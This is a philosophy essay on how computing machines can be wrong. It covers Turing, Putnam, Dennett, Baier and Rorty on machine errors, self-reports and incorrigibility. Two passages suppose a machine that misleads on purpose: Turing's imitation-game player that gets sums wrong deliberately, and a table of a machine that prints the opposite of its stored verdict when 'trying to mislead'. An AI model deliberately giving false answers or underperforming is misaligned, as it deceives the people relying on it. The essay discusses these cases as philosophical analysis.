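# Programming errors and machine errors: can a computing machine believe something other than what it says?

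## In what ways can a computer's answer be wrong?

A computer can print a false sentence because its hardware has failed, because its program contains a mistake, or because a sound program on sound hardware has drawn a false conclusion from the information it had. Engineers distinguish these causes because each calls for a different repair. Philosophers took them up in the mid-twentieth century, when electronic computers were new, because some of them resemble human failings, such as miscalculating, or calculating correctly and then misspeaking.

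In *Minds and machines*, first published in 1960, the American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that the puzzles of the mind–body problem all arise for "any computing system capable of answering questions about its own structure", and so do not depend on anything peculiar to human experience. On Putnam's account, such a machine could misreport its own state without having made a mistake about it. Another American philosopher, Richard Rorty, denied that this sheds any light on minds. The dispute depends on the difference between what a machine's program requires and what the machine physically does, which is easiest to see in a very small machine.

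### A machine with three states

Alan Turing, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), described a wheel that clicks round by 120 degrees once a second unless an outside lever stops it. A lamp lights in one of the wheel's three positions, which Turing labelled q1, q2 and q3. The whole behaviour of the device fits in a few lines:

| | Wheel at q1 | Wheel at q2 | Wheel at q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
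| Next position, lever off | q2 | q3 | q1 |
| Next position, lever on | q1 | q2 | q3 |
| Lamp | off | off | on |

This is a machine table, the complete list of rules for what a machine does next, given its present state and input. It is the machine's program in the abstract. Anyone who knows the wheel's current position and how the lever will move can work out its position at any later second. Larger machines have tables too, but they are too long for anyone to write out. Turing estimated that the computer then working at Manchester had about 2 to the power 165,000 states.

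The table doesn't specify brass or gear teeth, so it would also describe a machine built from electrical relays, with three patterns of open and closed switches in place of the three wheel positions. In *What is functionalism*, the philosopher Ned Block likewise notes that one machine might realise a given state of its table with gears and pulleys, and another might realise it electronically. Such a state is a logical state, defined only by its place in the table. For example, q3 is the state that lights the lamp and changes to q1 when the lever is off. A structural state is a physical condition of one particular machine, such as a worn tooth, a dead bulb or a failed vacuum tube.

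Witold Hensel (2008), in *From Weak to Strong Functionalism, and Back*, retells Putnam's example of robots discovering that "Whenever I am in state A, flip-flop 105 is on." A flip-flop is an electronic switch that holds one of two positions. "State A" names a logical state, which each robot can report without opening its casing. Whether flip-flop 105 is on is a structural fact, and the robots need a theory of their wiring to learn it. A robot with different wiring could be in state A without having a flip-flop 105.

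Suppose the bulb on Turing's wheel burns out. When the wheel reaches q3, the lamp stays dark, although the table requires light. This is a machine error, a departure from the program that has a physical cause. The sequence of states is undisturbed, since the wheel is in q3 and will move on to q1 a second later as it should, but somebody who watched only the lamp would get the wheel's position wrong. If a tooth jams instead, the wheel stays at q2 when it should move to q3. This disturbs the sequence of states, but the dark lamp is then an accurate sign of the wheel's position.

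Putnam's argument concerned a slightly more complex device, the Turing machine, which has a table of this sort, a tape divided into squares, a scanner that reads one square at a time and a device that prints on it. Hensel borrows a small example from the logician Stephen Kleene. If the scanner finds a 1, the machine leaves it there and moves one square to the right. If it finds a 0, the machine prints a 1 in its place and stops. An operator who starts the machine at the left end of a row of three 1s, followed by a 0, gets a row of four. The machine's table contains only rules about marks, but people who count in strokes will interpret the result as adding one to three.

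### Turing on machines and mistakes

In his paper, Turing lists things that various critics said no machine could ever do, including "make mistakes." He found this complaint curious and offered two replies.

"Computing Machinery and Intelligence" describes Turing's imitation game, in which an interrogator puts typed questions to a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. One objection was that the machine might give itself away by never getting a sum wrong. Turing answered that a machine programmed for the game would give wrong answers on purpose. One of the paper's sample answers, given after a pause of about thirty seconds, is that 34957 and 70764 add up to 105621. The true sum is 105721. A machine could give that answer with the correct total in its store, every part working, and the program doing what its author wanted. Turing added that a mechanical fault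 in such a machine would probably show itself as an unsuitable choice of which mistake to make.

Turing's second reply has had the more lasting influence. He thought the complaint confuses two kinds of mistake. One is an error of functioning, which happens when a mechanical or electrical fault makes the machine behave differently from how its designers intended. Philosophers like to ignore this possibility, and when they do, they are discussing "abstract machines", which are mathematical fictions. An abstract machine cannot malfunction, by definition, so in this sense machines never make mistakes. It has no bulb to burn out, and a wheel that didn't follow the table would be a different abstract machine.

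A machine makes an error of conclusion when it types a false proposition, such as "3 + 1 = 5". This can happen only if its output has a meaning; four strokes on a tape, for example, are neither true nor false. Turing left open whether the machine or the people reading its output must supply the meaning, and for his purpose it did not matter. In one of his examples, a machine does nothing but type "0 = 1" repeatedly. In another, it draws conclusions by scientific induction, that is, by generalising from observed cases, a method that is bound to give false results sometimes. People make the same kind of error. Turing remarked that most English children decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

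Turing's two terms can apply to the same mistake. "Error of functioning" names a cause, and "error of conclusion" names a result, whatever its cause, so a single false printout can be both. *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations* (Buda, Manganini and Primiero, 2025) instead interprets the pair as failures in the physical execution of a program and failures in its design. That reading makes an error of conclusion a programming error, a fault in the program that the machine carries out exactly. Turing's own examples don't fit this reading. The machine that types "0 = 1" may be doing exactly what its programmer wanted, and an inductive machine can go wrong with no flaw in its design beyond the risk present in all induction.

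### Four ways to print "9 is prime"

Suppose an operator asks a machine whether 9 is prime, meaning that 1 and 9 are the only whole numbers that divide it exactly, and the machine prints "9 is prime". This is wrong, since 3 times 3 is 9. A correct program would divide 9 by 2 and then by 3, find that the second division leaves no remainder, store the result "not prime" in memory, and print "9 is not prime".

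A computer may report that 9 is prime because a relay has stuck. The program is correct, but when the machine divides 9 by 3, the relay that should register a remainder of zero stays open. The machine therefore stores the result "prime", and the printer types what is stored. This is both a machine error and a miscomputation, a failure in the computation itself rather than in printing its result.

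A、computer may also divide correctly but print the answer wrongly. For example, the store holds "not prime" and the machine sends "9 is not prime" to the printer, but a fault there drops the word "not". This is also a machine error, though the computation is sound. Putnam called this sort of wrong printout a "verbal slip".

The hardware may instead be perfect, but the programmer, who meant to test every possible divisor, wrote a test for 2 only. Dividing 9 by 2 leaves a remainder of 1, so the machine records "prime" and prints it. Among the 49 odd numbers from 3 to 99, this program is right about the 24 that are prime and wrong about the other 25. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2015), in *On malfunctioning software*, trace design errors to the people who produced the software and observe that badly designed software may well work correctly "for the unintended design". This program, for example,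 correctly tests whether a number is odd, although the programmer meant it to test for primes.

The last possibility involves a program designed to adopt a simple rule that covers the examples it is shown and apply that rule to new cases. The operator shows it 3, 5 and 7 as examples of primes. It adopts the rule that every odd number above 1 is prime, so it wrongly answers that 9 is prime. No part has failed and the program has generalised as its author intended, but it was given too few examples.

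| What happened | Verdict in the store | Machine error? | Programming error? | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A relay stuck during the division | prime | yes | no | free the relay |
| The printer dropped a word | not prime | yes | no | mend the printer |
| The program tests division by 2 only | prime | no | yes | add the missing divisors |
| The program generalised from 3, 5 and 7 | prime | no | no | supply more examples, 9 among them |

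All four are errors of conclusion because they end in the same false sentence, but only one is a programming error. A programming error also does not always lead to an error of conclusion. The program that tests only division by 2 will print "7 is prime", which is true, and the machine with the stuck relay would print it too.

The printout alone is not enough to distinguish the four kinds of error. Running the same program on a second machine would help, because the false answer would disappear if a relay or a printer had been at fault and recur if the trouble lay in the program or the examples. Further questions about odd numbers would not separate the last two cases, since the short program and the generalising program both print that 15, 21 and 25 are prime. The two programs differ in what their programmers meant them to do and in how they respond to a new example. If the operator enters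 the fact that 9 is not prime, the generalising program will look for another rule, but the short program cannot use the information.

Engineers classify these mistakes in terms that do not correspond exactly to Turing's. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) warns that the meanings of "error", "fault" and "failure" vary between standards, and adopts the definitions in an international standard of 2017. In that standard, an error is a human action, or a state of the system, that produces an incorrect result; a fault is the manifestation of an error in software; and a failure is the system's inability to do what it is required to do. With the short program, the programmer's oversight would be the error, the missing divisors the fault, and the wrong answer about 9 the failure. The generalising program is harder to classify, because whether it failed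 depends on whether its job was to generalise from examples or to be right about primes. Buda and colleagues raise the same difficulty for present-day systems that learn from data, which can be functionally correct and still give incorrect outputs.

### False sentences and false beliefs

An utterance, such as the words "9 is prime" on the paper, is anything a machine prints, displays or speaks that a reader can take as a sentence, whether or not the machine means or believes it. Turing's errors of conclusion are errors in utterances and imply nothing about what the machine believes. A machine that repeatedly types "0 = 1" commits an error of conclusion each time, but hardly anyone would say it believes that 0 equals 1.

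According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers generally use "belief" for the attitude of taking something to be the case, whether or not the person is thinking about it at the time. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds that believing something typically disposes a person to act as if it were true. Taken together, these accounts suggest that a belief is a state that represents something as true and guides inference and action accordingly.

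One influential view, functionalism, holds that a mental state is defined by its causal role among inputs, outputs and other states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) describes this role as how the state functions in a system, rather than what the system is made of. A belief would then be more like Turing's q3 than like a brass tooth. Being built from relays and wheels would not in itself prevent a machine from having beliefs, and we would need to examine how the stored verdict affects the rest of the machine.

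Suppose each of the four machines then adds up the odd primes below 10, using the verdicts in its store. The right total is 15. The machine with the bad printer will get 15, because its store still holds "not prime" for 9, even though it printed "prime". The other three will include 9 and get 24. This is some reason to say that those three took 9 to be prime and that the machine with the bad printer did not.

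The example is far from conclusive. A sceptic can say that the store contains a switch setting which people read as "prime", that the setting only causes some further printing, and that no machine in the example believed anything. Someone less sceptical might still hesitate to attribute belief to the machine with the stuck relay, since an accident put the verdict there, or might attribute it only to the generalising program, which at least had some evidence for its conclusion. Accounts of belief disagree on these points, and so they disagree about which of the four cases, if any, involved a machine believing that 9 is prime.

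## How did Putnam separate a false report from a mistaken machine?

The machine with the bad printer stored the right verdict about 9 but printed the wrong one. Putnam's term "verbal slip" fits that case, but his own example, which he used to explain something about pain, was a machine that reports on itself.

Somebody could answer "How do I know Smith has a pain?" by pointing to Smith's groans. It is hard to think of a helpful answer to "How do I know I have a pain?", a question Putnam called "deviant", or logically odd, in *Minds and machines*. One traditional explanation is that each person has a private view of their own mind that nobody else can share. Putnam set out to find the same oddity in a Turing machine, where few people would explain it that way.

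### A machine that reports its own state

Putnam imagined a machine, T, working out the 3000th digit of π. Its table takes it through states A, B, C and so on until it has the digit. An objector asks how T can ascertain that it is in state A, and then that it is in state B. Putnam thought this objection was silly. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett quotes Putnam's reasons at length in his 1965 Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Mind and the Brain*.

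An explanation of how T ascertains something lists the states it passes through to reach the answer and the rules it follows. This list is very long for the 3000th digit of π. There is no such list for being in state A, because a machine does not enter a state by first working out that it is in that state.

T can pass through its states without first ascertaining that it is in them. If it had to ascertain that it was in state A before it could be in A, it would first have to go through a run of other states, say P, Q and R. But it could not enter P until it had ascertained that it was in P, which would take another run of states, and so on without end. T would never get started. Since machines do start, the requirement must be wrong. Putnam saw a similar mistake in the theory of knowledge. A woman may know that there is a chair in the room because of her sense experiences, but it doesn't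 follow that she first had to find out that she was having them.

This regress shows only that a machine must enter some states unchecked. It can still check many others. For example, an engineer could attach a second circuit that reads T's state at each step and records it. The regress would then stop at the second circuit, because nothing monitors that circuit's own states.

Now suppose that T's table includes the instruction to print "I am in state A" when in state A. Three rows are enough to show the effect:

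| State | What T prints | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| A | "I am in state A" | B |
| B | nothing | C |
| C | nothing | A |

Printing the sentence is part of what a machine in state A does, so there is almost nothing to say about how T ascertains that it is in A. Putnam wrote that the report "issues directly from the state it 'reports'", without any computation or additional evidence. Mandik (2011), in *Dennett's 1969 account of introspective infallibility*, reproduces these words from Dennett's first book, *Content and Consciousness* (1969). The only available answer, which Dennett called "degenerate", is that T knows that it is in state A "by being in state A".

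"Vacuum tube 312 has failed" is a different kind of report. Vacuum tubes switched the currents in early computers and often burned out. To check tube 312, T might send a pulse through it, compare the output with the correct output, and repeat the test in case a passing disturbance affected the result. The question "How does T ascertain this?" has a proper answer here: T goes through the series of states that make up the test. If the comparing circuit is faulty, T can miscompute, reach the false conclusion about itself that a good tube has failed, and report the failure.

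Putnam compared the report about the tube to "I have a fever", and the report about state A to "I am in pain". A man who thinks he has a fever may have felt his forehead or used a thermometer, and the thermometer may be broken. He doesn't need to check anything to say that he is in pain.

Putnam allowed that some accident might still make T's printer produce "I am in state A" when T was in a different state. He considered this not a miscomputation but "only, so to speak, a 'verbal slip'". Suppose that T is in state C and a short circuit in the printer produces the sentence. T then moves to A, as it should, and prints the sentence again. Anyone reading the tape will find the sentence at two consecutive steps, whereas a working machine prints it at one step in three. The short circuit did not disturb the sequence of states, and T never computed that it was in A.

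A machine's report can also be true when its computation has failed. Suppose a fault sends T from B back to A when it should have gone on to C. T then prints "I am in state A", which is true. Dennett similarly argues that if a machine behaves as a machine in state B does, it is in state B, even if a breakdown put it there when it should have been in another state.

Putnam intended only a limited comparison with people. In *Functionalism, computationalism, and mental states*, Piccinini (2004) points out that the 1960 paper rejects the claims that machines think and that they can properly be said to use a language. A "verbal slip" by T is therefore a figure of speech. Putnam also doubted that human mental states form "a causally closed system" as a Turing machine's states do. T's present state and the mark under its scanner determine what it does next, but a person's thoughts and impressions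 may not determine what she thinks next. As Piccinini reads him, Putnam was not yet a functionalist in 1960. He became one within a few years and later argued against the view.

### Dennett's seeing machine

Dennett thought Putnam's argument could explain why people seem unable to be wrong about their own thoughts. He argued against the idea that a little man in the head watches a screen and reports what he sees. People often misidentify things in the world, so anyone who holds this view has to explain why the little man never misidentifies what is on his screen. Dennett's solution was to reject both the little man and the screen.

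In his thesis, Dennett describes an imaginary machine with two television cameras for eyes and a radar for judging distance. An analyser uses their signals to work out what is in front of the machine. Its output goes to a speech centre, which prints English sentences such as "I see a man approaching". Many things could make this machine print a falsehood. Someone could wheel a dummy towards it, or record the signals from a real man's approach and play them back in an empty room. The analyser could break down. The speech centre could also go wrong, although Dennett supposes that feedback loops catch most of its errors before or after printing.

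He then asks whether the speech centre could mistake one output of the analyser for another. He answers that it "cannot misidentify the output", because it doesn't identify the output at all. The speech centre puts the output into English without first inspecting it, just as a light bulb comes on without recognising any quality in the current. *Content and Consciousness* reaches the same conclusion about a Turing machine that reports its logical states. Mandik quotes Dennett as saying that such a machine, like a person reporting her own thoughts, would be "invulnerable to all but 'verbal' errors".

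Suppose the engineers make the machine print "I seem to see a man approaching" instead. The dummy and the broken analyser no longer make the sentence false, because it is not a claim about what is really there, and only a verbal error could make it false. Dennett remarks that the engineers could get the same effect by leaving the wording alone and hanging a sign on the machine to disclaim responsibility for fraudulent input and errors of analysis.

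In this design, the machine is mistaken when a fault in the analyser changes the message, and it gives a false report when a fault in the speech centre changes only the wording. For example, if the analyser's output amounts to "no man approaching" and the speech centre drops the "no", the machine has misreported what it seemed to see but has not made a mistake about it.

### Can a state be misreported if nothing identifies it?

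The step from "does not identify its states" to "can make only verbal errors" needs more support than Putnam and Dennett gave it. Suppose that T's programmer carelessly copies the printing instruction into the row for B. T will now print "I am in state A" whenever it is in B, even though every part is working. This false report comes from a programming error. It isn't a verbal slip in Putnam's sense, because there was no accident in the printer, and T didn't miscompute its state, because it never computed it.

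Dennett has a possible answer, since his thesis treats the correctness of the printed messages as relative to the rules of language in the machine's program. One could argue that, by the altered program's rules, "I am in state A" means that T is in A or B, so the report is true. But this answer would work for any program. We could always interpret a sentence as meaning whatever state produced it, and no machine would ever misreport its own state. One machine's table does not determine what English sentences mean, and by their English meanings, a badly programmed machine's reports about itself can be wrong every time.

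It is also difficult to say when T is in state A. On Dennett's definition, T is in A if and only if it does what the table specifies for A, which includes printing the sentence. If the printer jams and T moves on to B without printing anything, it has not done everything the table specifies for A, nor what it specifies for B or C. Taken literally, the definition implies that T was in no state, so there was no state A for it to have left unreported. To say that T was in A and only the printer failed, we have to give the move to B more weight than the missing sentence. A verbal slip is therefore possible only if a state has effects besides the report. T's state A has one other effect, the move to B, and the stored verdict in the prime-number machine had more, since the machine could use it to add up primes.

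Even if T cannot be mistaken about its state, it may not follow that T knows its state. Dennett borrows Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a man who insists that he knows his own height and, as proof, puts a hand on his head. The man cannot be wrong, but only because he has not asserted anything. Dennett used the example against philosophers who had narrowed their reports of experience until no error was possible, which he thought left them nothing to be right about. The same objection applies to T. The lamp on Turing's wheel is never mistaken about the wheel's position, but nobody would say the lamp knows it. Putnam's argument gives good reason to think that T can print a false report without being mistaken about its state, but it does not show that T knows its state when the report is true.

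Whether people resemble T in this respect depends partly on how the brain works. The Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart had suggested that when people describe their experiences, they report that what is going on in them is like what went on at some other time. Dennett took this to require a stage in the brain that compares the brain's own processes. He conceded that the brain might have had such a stage, and that it would then make sense to ask how the brain ascertains which experience is occurring. A comparison can be wrong, so such a brain could misidentify its experiences. Dennett thought that brains do not work this way, but the regress argument cannot settle the matter. Rorty, in *Dennett on awareness*, thought it "dead wrong" to look for the answer in the workings of a person's parts.

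### Baier's objection

Putnam soon gave up the simple machine. Putnam (1964), in *Robots*, called it an "evincing" model, because the machine's report shows its state much as a groan shows pain, and considered the model "obviously over-simple". He instead imagined a community of robots that speak English, have sense organs, construct theories and know no more about their own insides than the ancient Greeks knew about the nervous system.

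The philosopher Kurt Baier had objected to the comparison in an unpublished paper for a colloquium in 1962. Baier argued that when a man says it looks as if there is something red in front of him, he says so because he knows he is having the sensation, not simply because the sensation causes him to speak. A robot says the same words because some internal state, such as flip-flop 72 being on, causes it to. Baier concluded that the two cases are fundamentally different.

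Baier's objection is a serious one for the 1960 machine. Putnam had explained that it is odd to ask how T knows its state because the state produces the report directly, which left no place for knowledge between the two. Hensel thinks the objection works only against this model, which he traces to Wittgenstein's view that sensations are not objects of knowledge.

Putnam conceded that this model is too simple to describe adequately what people do when they report sensations, and added that it is too simple for a sophisticated robot as well. He then asked what it is for a person to know that she has a sensation. Some philosophers held that having a sensation and knowing that one has it are the same thing, in which case a robot that can have a sensation can also know that it has one. A. J. Ayer held that the person must be able to describe the sensation. Putnam's robot could also do this. It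 might describe its sensation as that of a large red expanse and, if asked whether the shade was uniform, answer that it thought so.

Gilbert Ryle had proposed that to know something is to be disposed to say and do a wide range of appropriate things. A robot could have any disposition a person has, so Putnam could have accepted this account and claimed another success. He rejected it because he thought that knowing is "only mediately related to behavior". A woman who knows the answer to a question will give it if she wants to and is not confused. If she wants to answer correctly, she will, provided she knows the answer and wants nothing else more. We cannot say what her knowledge or her desire would lead her to do without mentioning the other, so no list of behaviour will define either state separately.

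A robot could have internal states connected in the same way. Putnam imagined a robot philosopher protesting, as Baier had, that its "sensation" does not merely cause it to speak. The robot also "understands" the words, "knows" that it has the "sensation" and "wishes" to tell the other robots about it. Putnam thought Baier and the robot would both be right. Knowing and wishing are among the causes of what a person says, so "he said it because he knew" and "something caused him to say it" can both be true of the same utterance.

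Baier's contrast also relied partly on the fact that people can report their sensations while knowing nothing about their brains. Putnam replied that a robot, too, can correctly say that something looks red to it and add that it has no idea what a flip-flop is.

Putnam also gives a new explanation of why certain reports by the revised robots are incorrigible, meaning that no accepted procedure allows others to overrule them. A robot that discovers it was wrong to call something red will say "well, it looked red", but it will never say that the thing looked as if it looked red. According to Putnam, this is because any state that a robot cannot tell apart from "looks red" counts as "looks red", so long as the robot has a normal command of the language and is not confused. In 1964 he thus used a rule for the word "looks" to rule out mistakes, whereas in 1960 he had relied on the direct connection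 between state and printer.

### How a belief can go unspoken

In the 1960 model, the table specifies that T prints "I am in state A" when it is in state A, so T cannot be in A without printing this unless something breaks. But if a state leads to an utterance only in combination with other states, a machine that is working correctly can be in that state and print nothing, or print the opposite.

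Take the prime-number machine again and give it a second set of states for what it is trying to do. Its answer to the question whether 9 is prime will then depend on both:

| | Trying to answer truthfully | Trying to mislead | Trying to keep the answer secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes 9 to be prime | "9 is prime" | "9 is not prime" | silence |
| Takes 9 not to be prime | "9 is not prime" | "9 is prime" | silence |

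"9 is prime" appears in both rows, so we can't tell from the printout what the machine takes to be true. If the machine takes 9 not to be prime and prints the sentence to mislead, it has made neither a verbal slip nor a miscomputation, because it computed correctly and printed what it meant to print. Putnam's two terms from 1960 therefore don't cover lies. Turing's imaginary player of the imitation game is an example of such a machine, since it gets sums wrong on purpose.

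A verbal slip, then, is an utterance that accidentally departs from the one the machine's other states called for. The same words from the same machine could be a slip if it was trying to be truthful and a lie if it was not. To tell which, an observer would have to know what the machine was trying to do as well as what was in its store.

Putnam had already moved in this direction in *The mental life of some machines*, a paper he delivered in 1962, which extends the machine comparison to preferring, believing and feeling. As Piccinini reports, Putnam argued there that nobody can know for certain what a person believes without knowing something about the person's functional organisation. He held that describing this organisation differs in kind from describing what the person is made of, or everything the person does or would do. If so, a person can hold a belief without ever expressing it,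 and this involves no paradox.

In *Toward a Cognitive Theory of Consciousness* (1978), Dennett gave his own machine a similar middle layer, a control unit that queries a short-term memory and assesses the answer. The unit may censor the answer, interpret it in the light of other information, draw inferences from it or pass it on unchanged. It then sends an order to the part that speaks. Dennett compared the speaking part to a White House press secretary, who can publish only the information he receives, while the administration acts on much more.

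He supported the model with an experiment by Lackner and Garrett, who played different recordings into people's left and right ears and asked them to attend to one side. That side played ambiguous sentences such as "He put out the lantern to signal the attack", which can mean that he extinguished the lantern or that he set it outside. Some people heard "He extinguished the lantern" in the other ear. They could not report having heard it, yet they favoured that interpretation more than the comparison group did. This is good evidence that information can guide a person's thinking without her being able to report it. It is weaker evidence of an unspoken belief, since the information may have affected only how people interpreted one sentence.

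A machine could also satisfy the table of truthful, misleading and secretive answers with just two switches, one for the verdict and one for the aim, and few people would call those a belief and a wish. Putnam required much more of his robots. They were "psychologically isomorphic" to human beings, by which he meant that the simplest and most revealing account of their behaviour would use the same psychological states as the best account of ours. He also thought that anyone who understands a word such as "pain" must have learned to use it in reports, and must be ready to accept other people's reports when there is no special reason to distrust them. An utterance is therefore still evidence of the state behind it, although the state can exist without the utterance.

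### Is the robot conscious?

Putnam still put quotation marks around the robots' "knowledge" and "sensations". A robot's "knowing" would play the same part in its behaviour as knowing plays in ours, but he allowed that it might not be knowing if the robot was not conscious. In the last part of his paper, he considers whether Oscar, a robot psychologically isomorphic to a human being, is conscious.

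Putnam found no good argument for or against the robot Oscar being conscious. He quickly dismissed the objections that a robot only plays back its programmer's wit, like a phonograph, and that it has no character of its own because somebody could reprogram it. The philosopher Paul Ziff had argued that a mechanism cannot be alive, and that what isn't alive cannot be conscious. Putnam answered that most people can imagine a robot that is in love or hates human beings, whereas nobody can imagine a married bachelor. Ziff might be right that Oscar is not alive, but the meanings of the words do not prove it.

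Putnam also rejected the arguments in Oscar's favour. One of them holds that words such as "anger" and "pain" get their whole meaning from a psychological theory, so they must apply to anything that fits the theory, including Oscar. Putnam objected that "I am in pain" would then be partly a hypothesis about that theory. On that view, a man in severe pain could sensibly say that he thought he was in pain but was not sure, and studies of other people might prove him wrong.

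That left the view that Oscar may or may not be conscious and that we can never find out which. Putnam replied with a story in which the robots build robots of their own, which he called ROBOTS. A robot philosopher wonders whether ROBOTS have "sensations" and decides that it can never find out. Putnam thought we could see that the philosopher was confused, because it has a complete physical and psychological description of the ROBOTS and no reason to suppose that a further property is hidden from it. He suggested that we are in exactly the same position with Oscar. A reader who already believes that there is a hidden fact about Oscar may well think that the robot philosopher was right to wonder.

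Putnam concluded that whether robots are conscious "calls for a decision and not for a discovery". Until people decide whether to treat robots as fellow members of our linguistic community, he held, the statement that Oscar is conscious is neither true nor false. Rogers Albritton, who commented on the paper at the symposium where Putnam presented it, thought him "too ready to give robots the vote", and doubted some of the assumptions about human beings behind the idea of a psychologically isomorphic robot. Putnam said that he wanted to find out what our concepts are, not to improve them. If there had to be a decision, however, he preferred to count the robots as conscious, because he thought discriminating between soft and hard bodies was as silly as discriminating between people by skin colour.

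## Why did Rorty reject the comparison with first-person reports?

Rorty agreed with Putnam that the special standing of "I am in pain" does not come from a private view of the mind. He traced it to the custom of accepting one another's word about such things. No machine table contains that custom, so he thought a table could not explain why a person has the last word on her own pain.

### Reports that nobody may overrule

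In "Incorrigibility as the Mark of the Mental" (1970), Rorty argued that thoughts and sensations differ from everything physical in how people treat sincere reports of them. If a woman says her tooth hurts and her dentist finds nothing wrong with it, he will look for another source of the pain rather than tell her she isn't in pain.

Schwitzgebel (2006), in *No unchallengeable epistemic authority, of any sort, regarding our own conscious experience*, quotes Rorty's definition. A person S incorrigibly believes that p at a time t if and only if:

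1. S believes that p at t, and
2. there are "no accepted procedures by applying which it would be rational" to conclude that p is false, given that S believes it at t.

The second condition is weaker than infallibility because it concerns what other people could show. The philosopher Frank Jackson used "incorrigibility" for a stronger claim, that believing oneself to be in pain logically entails being in pain. Tortoreto (2024), in *Privileged Accessibility as Incorrigibility*, points out that on Rorty's definition the believer may be mistaken, but nobody has an accepted way to prove it. A. J. Ayer expressed a similar view in 1963: "He may not be infallible, but still his word is sovereign."

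This helps answer the objection that people who cannot be wrong cannot be right either, which is the point of Wittgenstein's example of the man with a hand on his head. David Armstrong had raised it against the idea that introspection is infallible. The objection does not apply to Rorty's definition, which leaves room for error. A sceptic may still wonder what an undetectable error would amount to. But the definition mentions only the procedures that people accept at present, and neurologists may one day persuade them to accept others.

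Rorty applied the strict definition only to thoughts and sensations, which he called mental events. He classed beliefs, desires, emotions and intentions as mental features, and held that a person's later behaviour can be good enough evidence to overrule what she sincerely said about them. Suppose a man says he believes the ice on a lake will hold him, but then walks the long way round, although he is late and has learned nothing new about the ice. His friends may reasonably conclude that he never believed it, even if he spoke sincerely. Rorty called reports of mental features nearly incorrigible, because people seldom overrule them, and thought they were harder to overrule the more particular and short-lived the feature was.

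Leach and Tartaglia, in their *Introduction* to Rorty's early papers, explain that he took from Wilfrid Sellars the idea that incorrigibility is a linguistic practice. He thought the practice might one day end, and it could then turn out that there are no mental entities. Rorty also imagined a people, the Antipodeans, who report only states of their nerves where others report sensations. He argued that nobody could identify a single thing that both kinds of speaker were describing.

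R. I. Sikora examined this argument in *Rorty's Mark of the Mental and His Disappearance Theory* (first published in 1974). Rorty accepted one of Sikora's points, that Rorty's view needs a mark of the mental that an event could have and later lose. In his reply, *More on Incorrigibility*, he compared being mental to being a capital crime. When a legislature abolishes the death penalty, murder remains the same act but is no longer a capital crime. Similarly, if people came to trust a brain scan over the word of the woman in the dentist's chair, her pain would no longer be a mental event.

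Many readers will object that her tooth would hurt just as much. If so, Rorty's criterion describes the status of her report but not the pain she is reporting. Tortoreto, who is sympathetic to the criterion, also finds that it gives at best a sufficient condition for being a mental event. It doesn't cover standing beliefs and desires, which people have even when they aren't thinking about them.

The Hogan twins, who are joined at the head, raise another difficulty. A bridge of tissue connects their brains, and they report direct awareness of each other's sensations. This is a problem for the philosopher Katalin Farkas, who holds that a state is mental if its subject has access to it that nobody else has. Tortoreto thinks Rorty's criterion fits the case better, since no outside test could correct either twin. But if the twins gave opposite reports of one shared sensation, each report would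 be evidence against the other. We seem to accept a person's word about their sensations partly because usually nobody else can report them directly. A machine is rarely the only possible source of reports about its state, because an engineer can attach a second circuit that reads the same state.

### The argument of 1972

In *Functionalism, Machines, and Incorrigibility*, published in 1972 and reprinted in 2014, Rorty claims that the notion of a functional state cannot help to clarify the notion of a mental state unless something like Putnam's account of privacy in machines is acceptable. He also claims that "nothing like this interpretation is going to work".

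Rorty starts from the American philosopher Jerry Fodor's description of functional states. According to Fodor, ordinary psychology explains behaviour by inner states such as beliefs and desires, and all we know about these states is their role in producing behaviour. Rorty remarks that they sound much like Ryle's dispositions. But Ryle's followers hoped to define a belief entirely by movements and sounds, whereas functionalists accept that the definition must mention other beliefs and desires.

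Rorty's 1970 definition suggests a way to reconstruct the rest of the argument. It makes the authority of the subject's own report the mark of a mental event. Many things without minds have states with a causal role. For example, when a lift is waiting at the third floor, that state and the next button pressed together determine where it goes. On Rorty's definition, a machine can shed light on mental events only if its reports have the same authority as a subject's reports of those events. Putnam's machine T was supposed to meet this condition, because its report "I am in state A" comes directly from the state.

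However, making a report directly does not give it authority. When a short circuit made T print "I am in state A" while it was in state C, Putnam classed the printout as a verbal slip. Calling it a slip requires some way of establishing that T was in C, such as reading the tape or testing the relays. Engineers accept the results of these procedures over T's report. Putnam had shown that T needs no evidence to make its report, but other people can still have evidence against it. The lamp on Turing's wheel also comes on without relying on evidence, and anyone can check it by looking at the wheel.

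Dennett's seeing machine has a related weakness. Rorty noticed in 1970 that "this looks brown" can either report an experience or just avoid claiming that the thing is brown. Dennett had said that his engineers could replace the words "I seem to see" with a sign disclaiming responsibility for errors. If those words are just a disclaimer, they are hard to refute only because they report nothing, and the machine's immunity from correction is no reason to think that it has experiences.

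A defender of Putnam could answer that a neurologist might one day check a woman's report of pain the way an engineer checks T's. The difference between her and T would then lie in what people know how to do, not in how she and T work inside. Rorty could accept this, since he thought incorrigibility was a custom anyway. But it limits what his argument proves, because nothing about relays would prevent people from extending the custom to a machine.

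This reading also fits Rorty's claim in the 1972 paper, as Leach and Tartaglia describe it, that our psychological talk about computers comes from "animism". Animism is useful here because people designed computers to act in characteristically human ways. Once we talk this way, we look for internal states of the machine that match our psychological words, and we find them. On this view, the likeness between minds and machines results from how we chose to describe the machine. Rorty added that logical states are too easy to come by for their presence to explain anything. This argument depends on what determines which program a machine is running. He still thought Putnam had made a sound and important point against the traditional theories of mind, one that would be clearer without functionalism.

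His first claim looks doubtful for beliefs. Fodor's examples were beliefs and desires, and on Rorty's own account reports of these are only nearly incorrigible. A functionalist can say that a belief is a state with a certain role, and that the speaker's word is merely good evidence of it. She doesn't need Putnam's privacy. The example of the man at the lake supports her, because his friends overruled him by considering how a belief about the ice would have affected his route.

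Rorty could reply that beliefs and desires did not give rise to the mind-body problem. Tortoreto quotes his remark that if people had only the notion of one another believing, desiring and acting accordingly, "we would not have had a mind-body problem at all". On this view, a functional account of belief may be correct, but it isn't an alternative to dualism, the theory that mind and body are different kinds of thing. This reply is reasonable, but it gives up the claim that we can learn nothing about belief from functional states.

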